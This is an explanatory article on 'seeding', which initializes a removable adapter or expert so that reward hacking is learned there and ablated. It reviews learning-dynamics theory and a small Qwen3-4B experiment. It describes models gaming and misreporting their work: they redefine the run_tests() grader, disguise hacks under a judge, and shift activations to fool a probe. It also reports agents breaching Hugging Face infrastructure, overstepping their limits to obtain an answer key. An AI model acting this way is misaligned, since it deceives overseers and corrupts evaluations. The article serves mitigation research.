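# Can initialization steer where undesired behaviours are learned inside a network?

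## What would seeding a module with a behaviour involve?

Seeding is a proposed way of training a neural network so that an unwanted behaviour ends up in a part that developers can remove. Before training, they add a removable set of parameters, called a module, with starting values that already point towards the behaviour. They then train everything as usual. They hope the network will learn the behaviour inside the module, where it has a head start, and that deleting the module will remove the behaviour. The remaining parameters, called the retained part, make up the model that people use.

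It is an open question whether initialization can do that much. One small public experiment from 2026 tried it directly, with partial success. The other evidence comes from related methods and from the theory of how networks learn.

### Where training puts a behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it keeps from one input to the next are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The numbers that a particular input produces on its way through the layers are activations. Training changes only the weights. For each batch of examples, a program computes a loss, which is high when the output is bad, and then a gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

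new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Repeating this many thousands of times is gradient descent. Reinforcement learning (RL) takes the same kind of step, but the signal is a reward for the model's own attempts rather than example answers.

Gradient descent slightly moves any weight whose movement would lower the loss, wherever it sits, so nothing in the rule assigns a behaviour to a place. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes gradient descent as etching a network's mechanisms into its parameter vector over many steps, and a mechanism can run across many components of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that only about 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters had changed. Those parameters lay in nearly every layer and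 nearly every weight matrix, so their small number may not make a behaviour easier to cut out. Training on example answers changed more of the network, leaving only 6 to 15 per cent of parameters untouched.

The network's visible units do not match its functions neatly either. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple functional pieces. In the attention layers, which move information between words, a piece typically spanned several attention heads, the parallel units that make up such a layer. Neither study looked at where a model stores an unwanted behaviour, but they give good reason to doubt that a developer could remove that behaviour and nothing else by deleting one neuron or layer after training. Seeding aims to arrange in advance for one known set of parameters to hold most of the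 behaviour.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the behaviour developers would most like to handle this way. It means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a clear example. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, programming problems from the LeetCode website, with 3.0 points for code that passes the tests and 0.5 for code that only compiles. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), which the model's own code can redefine. An answer that solves nothing can therefore get full marks by replacing the tests with something that always passes. The model learned to do this without being prompted to cheat, because it raised the training score.

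In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models the same chance to rewrite the tests. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often did so, but their own wrong solutions failed the new checks. They went back to honest attempts for a while but earned little reward on hard problems. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now using print statements that could not fail. They returned to it sooner when Wu and Tang made reward for honest attempts scarcer.

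The problem also occurs in larger models. Agents running on an internal OpenAI model breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation.

### What the module can be

The simplest dedicated module is an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the kind now in common use; the name is short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an incoming activation x produces

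output = Wx + BAx

A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, then W holds about 16.8 million numbers, and A and B together hold 65,536. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

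*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) points out that A and B cannot both start at zero. The gradient for B contains the factor Ax and the gradient for A contains the factor B, so if both matrices were zero, both gradients would be too, and training would never change either matrix. One of them therefore needs nonzero starting values, which are random by default but don't have to be.

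The module can also be an expert in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MoE layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small trained router that sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. The router multiplies the token's activation x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer runs the k highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token.

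If the router doesn't pick an expert for a token, that expert adds nothing to the output for that token and learns nothing from its prediction error. Seeding an expert therefore means choosing starting values for both the expert's own weights and the row of the router that produces its score. Recent models also tend to use many small experts rather than a few large ones, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) notes, so a developer might have to seed several experts to hold one behaviour.

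### A direction for the seed

The module starts with a behaviour direction, a vector in the model's activation space. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means. They record the activations at some layer on examples that show the behaviour and on matching examples that do not, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

A toy model with three activations per layer shows the arithmetic. Suppose two answers that cheat the tests produce (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two honest answers produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and the behaviour direction is their difference, (3, −1, 0). The third activation varies from answer to answer but has the same average in both groups, so its entry in the direction is 0. Multiplying a new answer's activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives its score.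 An answer with activations (4, 0, 5) scores 12, and one with (1, 2, 5) scores 1.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used such directions to change a model's behaviour by adding them to its activations as it ran. The method used hundreds of varied pairs to average out noise. Wu and Tang used only 60 pairs of sentences, all unrelated to programming, to compute a direction for taking illegitimate shortcuts, and then scored the models' coding attempts with it. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt about 97 per cent of the time. For verbosity, formality and code style directions, the figure was 51 to 57 per cent, where 50 is chance. The shortcut direction also changed little during RL, which matters for seeding because developers have to compute it before training begins.

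In the toy model, a developer could seed an adapter of rank one (r = 1) by using (3, −1, 0) as the single row of A and leaving B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Ax is 12 for the answer that looks like cheating and 1 for the other. Because the gradient for B is proportional to Ax, the answer that looks like cheating moves B twelve times as far for an equal error at the output. Despite this head start, the rest of the network may still learn the behaviour, and a direction that separates hacks well from other answers may be a poor starting point for learning them.

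Some existing methods already start an adapter from something other than random numbers. *GoRA* (2025) lists PiSSA, which takes the starting values from the main components of the model's weights, EVA, which uses its activations, and LoRA-GA, which uses its gradients. These methods aim to improve performance, while seeding would use the same technique to influence where a behaviour is learned. The choice of starting values can also do damage. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* that PiSSA and a related method, both designed for training on example answers, collapsed in RL with automatically checked rewards. A seeded module could fail for a similar reason before anyone finds out whether the behaviour is learned there.

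### The proposal in four steps

For the coding model, the whole procedure would run like this:

1. The developers write a few dozen pairs of answers to programming problems, one that tampers with the tests and one that does not, and compute the behaviour direction from them.
2. They add a dedicated module and set its starting weights from that direction. They also make sure that parameters outside the module can learn.
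3. They train everything together on the ordinary objective, with the usual points for passing the tests. Nobody labels the model's attempts, and hacks earn as much as they did before.
4. They remove the module and deploy the retained part.

The second half of step 2 is needed to preserve the new programming skill. If the original weights stay fixed and only the seeded adapter trains, all learning goes into that adapter, and deleting it removes the skill along with the cheating. The developers therefore need to train other weights too, such as a second adapter that they intend to keep.

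Removing the module, or ablation, can mean zeroing it, deleting it, or resetting it to its starting weights. The difference matters when A and B both start with nonzero values. The adapter then alters the model before training begins, so developers subtract the starting product BA from W to compensate. Deleting the trained adapter would leave that product subtracted from W and so would not recover the original model. Resetting the adapter to its starting values does recover it, because this adds the product back.

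### Why not filter or penalize?

Developers can already address the behaviour more directly, by filtering bad examples out of the training data or penalizing the behaviour whenever it appears. Filtering removes only the examples that are labelled as bad. In RL, the model generates its own examples during training, so a person or program has to judge every attempt, and any hacks the judge misses stay in. Seeding needs only a few dozen written pairs and doesn't require judging individual attempts. If a direction as general as Wu and Tang's were good enough to use as a seed, it might even cover hacks nobody has thought of yet.

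A penalty has a different weakness, which is that the model may find it easiest to avoid the penalty by hiding the behaviour. Wong and colleagues penalized hacks flagged by a monitor, which was either a second language model acting as judge or a probe, a small classifier that runs on the model's activations. Most runs still ended in hacking. Under the judge, the model began to disguise its hacks. An explanation after the code accompanied 5 per cent of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29 per cent in judged ones. Under the probe, the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. This does not prove that penalties must fail. A simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, and wrong only at random, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or better accuracy, because random mistakes, unlike those of real monitors, leave no pattern to exploit.

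In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on a related method, Turner (2024) described the alternative to penalising undesired behaviour: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." With no penalty in the objective, training does not push the model to conceal the behaviour.

While the module is attached, the model can earn reward by cheating, but it gets no practice in solving the problems it cheats on. Once the module is removed, the retained part may be free of cheating but not very good at programming.

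### What a test has to measure

A fair test of seeding needs four measurements, including the rate of hacking with the module in place and the rate after the module is ablated. Both rates are needed because a low rate after ablation means little if the model never learned to hack.

The third is useful ability after ablation, since a model too damaged to write working code will not cheat successfully either. Ability has to be measured with the loophole disabled, because otherwise hacks would count as solutions. Wong and colleagues do this, as do Wu and Tang, who let the model rewrite the tests when measuring hacking but lock them when measuring ability.

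The fourth is a control, an otherwise identical run whose module starts from random numbers or from a different direction. In an invented example, a seeded model hacks on 60 per cent of problems with its module and 20 per cent without it, while a model with a randomly started module goes from 60 to 25. The seed then accounts for only five points of the drop, and the rest comes from removing a trained piece of the network, whatever it started as. The hacking that remains in the seeded model suggests some leakage, meaning that part of the unwanted learning ended up in the retained part. Results also vary by chance between runs, so a five-point gap in a single run would not show that the seed had an effect. Wong and colleagues repeated each of their runs ten times for this reason.

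### Seeds, masks and frozen modules

Two other methods also end with the removal of a module, but their results shouldn't be credited to seeding. Gradient routing uses masks to choose where the network learns something. Turner's example is knowledge about trees. When the training text contains a word like "tree" or "forest", the method sets the gradient to zero everywhere except in a few chosen dimensions, so only those can learn from that word. The starting weights don't need to favour any location, because the labels determine where learning happens at every step of training.

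To make a frozen module, developers first train an adapter until it shows the behaviour, then fix its weights and leave it attached while the rest of the model trains. Since the adapter already produces the behaviour, learning it in the other parameters would reduce the loss less.

Seeding has neither safeguard. The module starts with a weak form of the behaviour and must learn the rest during training, while every other trainable weight can also learn it.

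## Why can a head start decide which part of a network learns something?

Training changes a network only while its output still contains errors. If a seeded module removes most of the error early, the gradients for all the other weights shrink, and those weights learn little of the same behaviour. A small head start could therefore strongly affect where the network learns the behaviour. In simple networks, we can calculate the size of this effect.

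### One error for every pathway

Suppose two parts of a network each add a number to the output, p₁ and p₂, and the correct output is 1. The remaining error is

e = 1 − p₁ − p₂

and the loss is half its square. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to e times that weight's effect on the output. Both parts have the same e. If the first part already produces 0.9, the error is only 0.1 for the second part too, even if the second part has learned nothing.

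In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) described this as a race between pathways. They studied networks whose layers only multiply and add, with gates that switch pathways on or off for each example. In their equations, the error that drives a pathway is the target minus the combined output of all active pathways that end at the same place. These networks are simpler than real ones but can behave like them. On the XOR problem, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, the predicted learning curve closely matched simulations of a network with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs.

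A pathway learns faster if its input correlates more strongly with the target and if more tasks use it. The fastest pathway ends up supplying most of the answer. Saxe and colleagues found that this depends on small starting weights. With large random weights, the network already has enough features to solve the task, and training recombines them without changing them much. Theorists call this lazy learning, as opposed to rich or feature learning.

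### What a head start is worth

An invented example shows how much a head start matters. Two pathways must together produce an output of 1. The seeded pathway starts at 0.125 and the other at 0.027. All layers within a pathway start with the same weight, and training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow).

With one layer, a pathway is a single weight a, and its output is p = a. The weight grows at a rate equal to the error:

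da/dt = e

Both pathways have the same error at every moment, so they gain equal amounts. Together they gain 1 − 0.152 = 0.848, or 0.424 each, and finish at about 0.55 and 0.45, so the seeded pathway loses most of its relative advantage.

With two layers, the output is p = a × a. The effect of one weight on the output now depends on the size of the other, which gives

da/dt = a·e, and so dp/dt = 2p·e

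Each pathway grows in proportion to its size, so both grow by the same percentage. The ratio between them stays at about 4.6 to 1, and they finish at 0.82 and 0.18.

With three layers, p = a³, and the same steps give

da/dt = a²·e, and so dp/dt = 3p^(4/3)·e

The larger pathway now grows by a larger percentage. In both pathways, 1/a falls at the rate e, so the gap between their values of 1/a never changes. The weights start at 0.5 and 0.3, so 1/a starts at 2 and 3.33, a gap of 1.33. The final weights must have the same gap in 1/a, and their cubes must add up to 1. The final weights are therefore about 0.974 and 0.424, which give outputs of 0.92 and 0.08.

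Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) derived the general rule for linear networks in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. In a network with N layers, each independent component of the overall calculation grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. For one, two and three layers, the power is 0, 1 and 4/3. If developers deleted the seeded pathway after training, the leakage would be 45, 18 and 8 per cent respectively.

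### Starvation in classifiers

These calculations use squared error, but language models usually learn from examples with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Its gradient shrinks in a similar way. For a yes-or-no question, it is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer, a factor that falls from 0.5 when the model is guessing to 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure of the correct answer.

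*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named one consequence gradient starvation. The most frequent features in the data reduce the gradient for rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave a precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first would lower the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified classifier with two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples.

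Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated this effect with pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the digits' colour matched the correct answer 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. The network scored 91 per cent in training and 24 per cent in the test. A network trained on grey versions of the pictures scored 73 per cent in the test, so the shapes were learnable, but in the coloured pictures the network had already removed most of the error by using colour.

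Seeding affects where a network learns features through the same mechanism by which starvation affects which features it learns. A module that handles a behaviour early leaves little gradient for other weights to learn it from. This may also help explain absorption, in which the module that already handles labelled examples of a behaviour also learns the unlabelled ones.

### When one pathway learns nothing

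In the worked example, the slower pathway always learned something. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, asked when a head start is large enough to stop the slower pathway from learning anything. Their network has two hidden neurons and one output, and it learns a linear rule from random inputs. Each neuron is a pathway with input weights w and an output weight h. The analysis assumes that the input weights line up with the task early in training, and simulations support this assumption. After that, two numbers, w and h, describe each pathway, and its output is h × w.

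With suitably scaled inputs, the two numbers change at the rates

dh/dt = w·e and dw/dt = h·e

Therefore h² and w² grow at the same rate, and their difference never changes. Jarvis and colleagues call this difference, λ = h² − w², the weight imbalance. The pathway's output grows at the rate (h² + w²)·e, so of two pathways with equal output, the less balanced one learns faster. In a hypothetical example, a pathway with h = 2 and w = 0.1 and another with 0.447 for both weights each output 0.2, but the first learns about ten times as fast.

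A pathway's escaping time is the moment its output first rises above a small threshold, and its hitting time is the moment the output comes within a small distance of its final value. The network specializes if the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower one's escaping time. The faster pathway keeps reducing the error, which keeps delaying the slower one's escaping time.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated the outcome for many pairs of imbalances and plotted them as a phase diagram, a map of which starting conditions lead to which result. The diagram had a clear boundary beyond which the faster pathway's imbalance was so large relative to the slower one's that the slower pathway always stayed at least a full pass through the data away from starting to learn. Raising the slower pathway's imbalance could cancel the effect, so the relative imbalance at the start decided whether only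 one pathway learned.

This is the best theoretical support for seeding, but the head start comes from large output weights, not from a behaviour direction. Both pathways also learn a single task, so the theory doesn't show that a cheating habit and a useful skill would end up in different parts of the network.

### Checks in nonlinear networks

Jarvis and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. By changing the starting weights, they produced a ReLU network that specialized and a network with S-shaped (sigmoidal) units that did not, the reverse of what earlier work had suggested. The most important factor was how unequal the neurons' output weights were at the start, although the overall size of the weights also mattered.

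Another test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. It had several ReLU layers and was trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Starting the early layers of the compressing half with smaller weights, and its last layer with larger ones, made the numbers correspond more neatly to single properties of the picture. Reconstruction quality hardly changed, so overall performance can look the same whether or not a network has specialized.

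In a third test, an autoencoder with 2,048 hidden units was not explicitly trained to use only a few of them. As the starting imbalance increased, each unit responded to fewer pictures. But when training penalized activity in the hidden units, the starting imbalance made no difference, so an explicit training signal can cancel its effect.

*Get rich quick* (2024) found that linear networks learn new features rapidly only when their layers start in balance, whereas in nonlinear networks an imbalance that speeds up the earlier layers can help. The linear theory may therefore be a poor guide to how much imbalance a real network needs.

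Like ablation, elastic weight consolidation works only if the network has specialized. The method is used to teach a network a second task without erasing the first, by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the first. When the first task occupied one neuron, Jarvis and colleagues found a range of penalties that gave low error on both tasks, because the spare neuron could learn the second. When both neurons had learned the first task, the method could not identify which one to protect, so a strong penalty blocked new learning and a weak one let the network forget the first task.

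### Seeding an adapter

An adapter with the behaviour direction in A and zeros in B has the opposite imbalance to the one in the phase diagram, with large input weights and no output weights. Jarvis and colleagues did not analyse that case, but it is easy to work out if A stays fixed. Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, cite evidence that a randomly started A barely changes in ordinary fine-tuning, while B changes a lot. If A is fixed, the adapter's total change to the layer is

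−learning rate × (sum of full gradients) × AᵀA

apart from a scaling factor. The full gradients are the ones for the layer's complete weight matrix. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps the parts of them that lie along the rows of A and discards the rest. According to Malekmohammadi and colleagues, training A as well makes only a very small difference, on the order of the learning rate cubed.

Suppose that hacking appears in the layer's input as a direction v of length 1. One training step then changes the layer's response to v in proportion to

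output error × |Av|²

where |Av|² is the sum of the squared overlaps between v and the rows of A. For two vectors of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. All adapters on a layer have the same output error, so each one's share of the learning is proportional to its |Av|².

For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and two adapters with the same scaling factor. The dedicated adapter has a single row equal to v, so its squared overlap with v is 1. The retained adapter has 32 random rows of length 1. Each has an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, for a total of about 0.0078. The dedicated adapter's share of the combined overlap is therefore 1/1.0078, or about 99 per cent. Both adapters begin with zero output, so the dedicated adapter's only advantage is that it learns 128 times as fast.

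Reversing the seed's sign changes nothing, because the overlap is squared. Training then gives B the opposite sign too, so the product BA is unchanged. The seed determines which inputs the module responds to, but the module learns how to respond during training. A seed computed backwards, from honest answers minus hacks, should therefore work equally well, so it is a poor control. The sign does matter if B also starts with nonzero values.

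The 99 per cent also depends on a perfect seed and a weak competitor. The same formula gives these shares for a seed of length 1:

| Overlap between seed and v | Share against 32 random rows | Share against the full weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 1% |

The last column applies if developers also train the original weights. These receive the full gradient, so even a perfect seed gets only half of the learning in its layer. Making the seed ten times as long would raise its share to 99 per cent, but *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* notes that the values in A must be small in wide layers to keep Ax from becoming too large.

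The low overlaps in the table are plausible because the behaviour direction may account for only a small part of the activations behind a hacking attempt, which also reflect the programming language, the problem and much else. Useful skills can also overlap with the seed. If a skill's overlap is 0.3, 92 per cent of it goes into the dedicated adapter, and developers lose that share when they delete the adapter.

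### Evidence from ordinary adapters

Experiments on adapter performance suggest that starting values mainly affect speed. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that special starting values improved results at small learning rates, such as 0.00001. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared the original LoRA with nine variants, some of which used different starting values. Once each had a suitable learning rate, their best results were within 1 to 2 per cent of one another.

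This doesn't count against seeding, because an adapter that trains alone can make up for a slow start by taking larger steps, while one trained alongside a faster adapter may have no error left to learn from. None of these experiments measured where a behaviour was stored.

Other results suggest that a seed's advantage may shrink during training. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) describes an early phase in which an adapter's weights turn towards the directions the task needs, and they align better if they start smaller. The random rows of a retained adapter could turn towards the behaviour in the same way, but the calculation with a fixed A ignores this possibility. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that when A and B both start at random nonzero values, fine-tuning corrects the noise this adds to the model. Training could overwrite an unhelpful seed just as easily.

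Exact predictions for adapters are rare. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) splits the equations into simple, separate ones when the adapter starts along the main components of the model's weights, but its authors knew of no exact solution for the standard start.

### Adam reduces the advantage

Most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size. If Adam kept no memory of past gradients, every step would work this way.

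Equal steps change the worked example considerably. With two layers, the weights start at about 0.354 and 0.164, and both grow by 0.442 before the outputs add up to 1. The final outputs of the seeded and unseeded pathways are:

| Layers | Gradient flow | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.63 and 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.68 and 0.32 |

Equal steps also change the adapter example, because each row then contributes in proportion to its overlap with v instead of the square of that overlap. A random row's overlap typically has a magnitude of about 0.0125, so 32 rows contribute 0.4, compared with 1 from the seed. The dedicated adapter's share drops from 99 to about 71 per cent.

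Real Adam lies somewhere between these extremes, and it probably weakens the effect of a head start without removing it. The experimental evidence is mixed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small networks on data with two useful features. The networks trained with plain gradient descent relied on one feature, while those trained with Adam learned both. Training with Adam also gave better results on six benchmark datasets that contained misleading correlations. But Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam did not stop starvation in a simple two-feature task, and Jarvis and colleagues used Adam to train the autoencoder that specialized on 3D shapes.

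### When a behaviour is more than one direction

A real behaviour may involve many directions. In *LoRA-GA²*, He and Fan (2026) measure this for ordinary tasks with the effective rank of the gradient, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe it. They found that effective rank has to be considered separately from a layer's importance, since an important layer may need only one direction and a less important one may need many. Suppose that hacking is spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions and the seed covers one of them. Even with plain gradient descent, the dedicated adapter would learn only about a tenth of the behaviour. A developer could add more seeded rows but would need to know the other directions in advance.

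Those directions can also change during training, and He and Fan argue that a gradient measured only at the starting weights misses these later changes. Their method makes a short trial run of 64 steps, averages the gradients, restores the original weights and uses the average to set the adapter's starting values. On school mathematics problems, it scored about one point higher than the best competing method. A developer could build a seed from a trial run in the same way, but only if the model had begun to hack during that run.

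Starvation can also work against the seed. In another experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, less than 1 per cent of which showed blond men. The network was right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 40 per cent on its worst group, because it had learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour. A coding model might likewise learn to cheat when it sees signs that a problem is hard. If the retained part learned that connection first, that would reduce the gradient for a module seeded with a direction for tampering with tests.

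The neural race is also biased towards the retained part. Saxe and colleagues gave a network many kinds of input and output, with a separate task for each combination. The network could use a separate pathway for each task or one pathway shared by all of them. The shared pathway received useful gradients from every task, so it learned faster and came to dominate. This happened reliably once training covered about 40 per cent of the combinations.

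Honest programming and reward hacking both require the model to read the problem, write valid code and understand how the grader calls it. The retained part is likely to learn those abilities because every attempt uses them. That would do no harm if the dedicated module learned the final step, replacing the tests, but the seed would have to point to that step specifically.

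## What happened when initialization alone was tried?

An independent researcher who publishes as wassname posted the one direct test of seeding on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. The model, Qwen3-4B, trained on LeetCode problems in an environment with a loophole in the grading, and nobody labelled its attempts as hacks or honest work. With the seeded module in place, the trained model hacked on 52.9 per cent of test problems. After ablation, it hacked on 19.5 per cent and solved 17.2 per cent.

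Ablation clearly reduced hacking, but there is little evidence that the seed was responsible. Ablating a module seeded the opposite way reduced hacking about as much, and a similar experiment suggests that removing half of an ordinary adapter can have much the same effect.

### The loophole

The environment comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda with the run_tests() loophole described above. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can redefine it. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. If the model rewrites the tests but also solves the problem, the answer counts as correct.

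Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In the benchmark's own runs, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps of 256 attempts each. By the end, it hacked 79 per cent of the time, and in another 14 per cent of cases it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The evaluation picked the test function's name at random from ten alternatives, so the model had not simply memorized one name.

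Each of those runs took about three hours on four data-centre processors. wassname had a single, less powerful processor and cut each training step to about 32 attempts.

### Twenty pairs and two halves

wassname computed the behaviour direction from about 20 pairs, each made up of a cheating solution and a clean solution to the same LeetCode problem.

The dedicated module was one of two rank-r halves of a rank-2r adapter. The halves differed only in their starting weights, which were set by combining the behaviour direction with two existing methods, PiSSA and CorDA. Both halves trained on every attempt, with the same reward and no masks. After training, wassname ablated the dedicated half and kept the other.

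### PiSSA starts from the weights

Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, start an adapter from the largest components of the weight matrix that it modifies. They find these with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's overlap with a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, called the singular value, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

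PiSSA moves the r largest pieces of W into the adapter. Row i of A is √σᵢ times vᵢ, and column i of B is √σᵢ times uᵢ, so BA equals the sum of those pieces. The rest of W stays frozen. At the start of training, the frozen part and the adapter add up to W, so the model behaves as before.

For example, suppose W turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂). W has two pieces, with singular values 3 and 1. A rank-one adapter receives the larger piece and produces (3x₁, 0), and the frozen remainder produces (0, x₂).

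PiSSA also avoids the small early gradients of the usual LoRA initialization. After training on mathematics data, Mistral-7B correctly answered 72.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with PiSSA and 67.7 per cent with LoRA. Meng and colleagues also tried starting from the medium-sized and small pieces, and both did worse than the largest ones. But the size of a piece depends only on W, so PiSSA alone cannot steer an adapter towards a chosen behaviour.

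### CorDA adds examples of a task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CorDA*, use examples of a task to decide which pieces matter. They run 256 or so examples through the model and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then build the adapter in four steps:

1. Compute C = XXᵀ, whose entries are large for activations that tend to be large together in these examples.
2. Take the SVD of WC instead of W. Pieces that the task uses heavily now have larger singular values.
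3. Multiply each piece by the inverse of C, so that the pieces add up to W again. If C has no inverse, first add a small positive number to each entry on its diagonal.
4. Put r of the pieces into the adapter and freeze the others.

In the toy layer, suppose the second activation is three times as strong as the first in the task's examples and the two are uncorrelated. C then has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the singular values of WC are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 9 = 9. This reverses the order of the two pieces, so a rank-one adapter now receives the one that produces (0, x₂), although it was the smaller piece of W.

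Developers can train either the largest or the smallest pieces. Training the largest helps the model learn the task in the examples. LLaMA-2-7B scored 53.9 per cent on the school mathematics problems this way, compared with 51.5 with PiSSA and 42.7 with LoRA. Training the smallest protects the knowledge the examples represent, because the large pieces stay frozen. On a set of general knowledge questions, the same model scored 15.0 per cent before mathematics training, 1.9 after training with LoRA, and 9.4 after training with a CorDA adapter built from 256 of that set's training questions. The score was 8.9 per cent when the adapter was built from another trivia collection, and 7.2 when it was built from ordinary Wikipedia text.

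These results are encouraging for seeding because they show that starting weights can influence what fine-tuning overwrites, and that the examples don't have to match the protected knowledge exactly. But most of each weight matrix was frozen in these experiments, whereas in the seeding experiment the retained half of the adapter was as free to learn hacking as the dedicated half.

### Two halves with opposite signs

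Ordinary CorDA would also struggle to tell hacking from honest programming, because a hack and an honest answer to the same problem share most of their activations, whereas trivia questions and mathematics problems produce quite different ones. The experiment therefore used a variant, signed-CorDA, which starts the dedicated half from the hack-minus-clean difference in activations and the retained half from the opposite direction. wassname hoped this would make hacking easiest to learn in the dedicated half, so that the rest of the behaviour would end up there through absorption.

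Both halves start with nonzero A and B, so ablating a half here means resetting it to its starting weights. In the toy layer with the PiSSA start, if training raised the adapter's output from 3x₁ to 3.2x₁, a reset would remove only the 0.2x₁ that training added, whereas deleting the adapter would leave a layer that ignores x₁. Meng and colleagues likewise define the learned change as the trained product of the two matrices minus the starting product.

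### Did the direction of the seed matter?

In a control run, wassname swapped the signs, so that the dedicated half started from the clean direction and the retained half from the hacking direction. If initialization had determined where hacking was learned, ablation should have removed little of it. The ablated model hacked on about 22 per cent of problems and solved about 15 per cent, close to the main run's 19.5 and 17.2 per cent. wassname read this as some sign of an effect specific to the direction, but the difference is too small to support that.

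The evaluation used 32 test problems. None of the main results is a whole number of thirty-seconds, so each must come from more than one answer per problem. The figures after ablation match 25 hacks and 22 solutions out of 128, which could mean four answers to each problem. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, depends on the number of answers. Treating every answer as independent gives the following figures for the gap of 2.5 percentage points in hacking:

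| Answers per model | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.1 points | 0.25 |
| 128 | 5.1 points | 0.5 |
| 512 | 2.5 points | 1.0 |

Researchers usually look for a gap of at least about two standard errors, and reaching that here would take roughly 2,000 answers per model. With 128 answers, the data are consistent with anything from 12 points less hacking with the intended signs to 7 points more. The gap in solved problems is just as uncertain. The drop from 52.9 to 19.5 per cent is about three standard errors even with 32 answers, so ablation itself almost certainly had an effect.

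The linear model of an adapter also predicts that the adapter learns equally fast from initializations with opposite signs, but only if B starts at zero. With both matrices nonzero, the sign could matter, but it isn't obvious that the intended signs gave the dedicated half any initial advantage. Swapping them is therefore a weak control. A stronger control would initialize the module with an unrelated direction or random numbers, then ablate it in the same way.

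### Removing half of any adapter

The experiment did not test how much hacking would disappear if half of an unseeded adapter were removed. wassname did train three adapters with other starting weights, including PiSSA and CorDA, but kept each one whole. In those runs, the starting weights alone did not prevent hacking.

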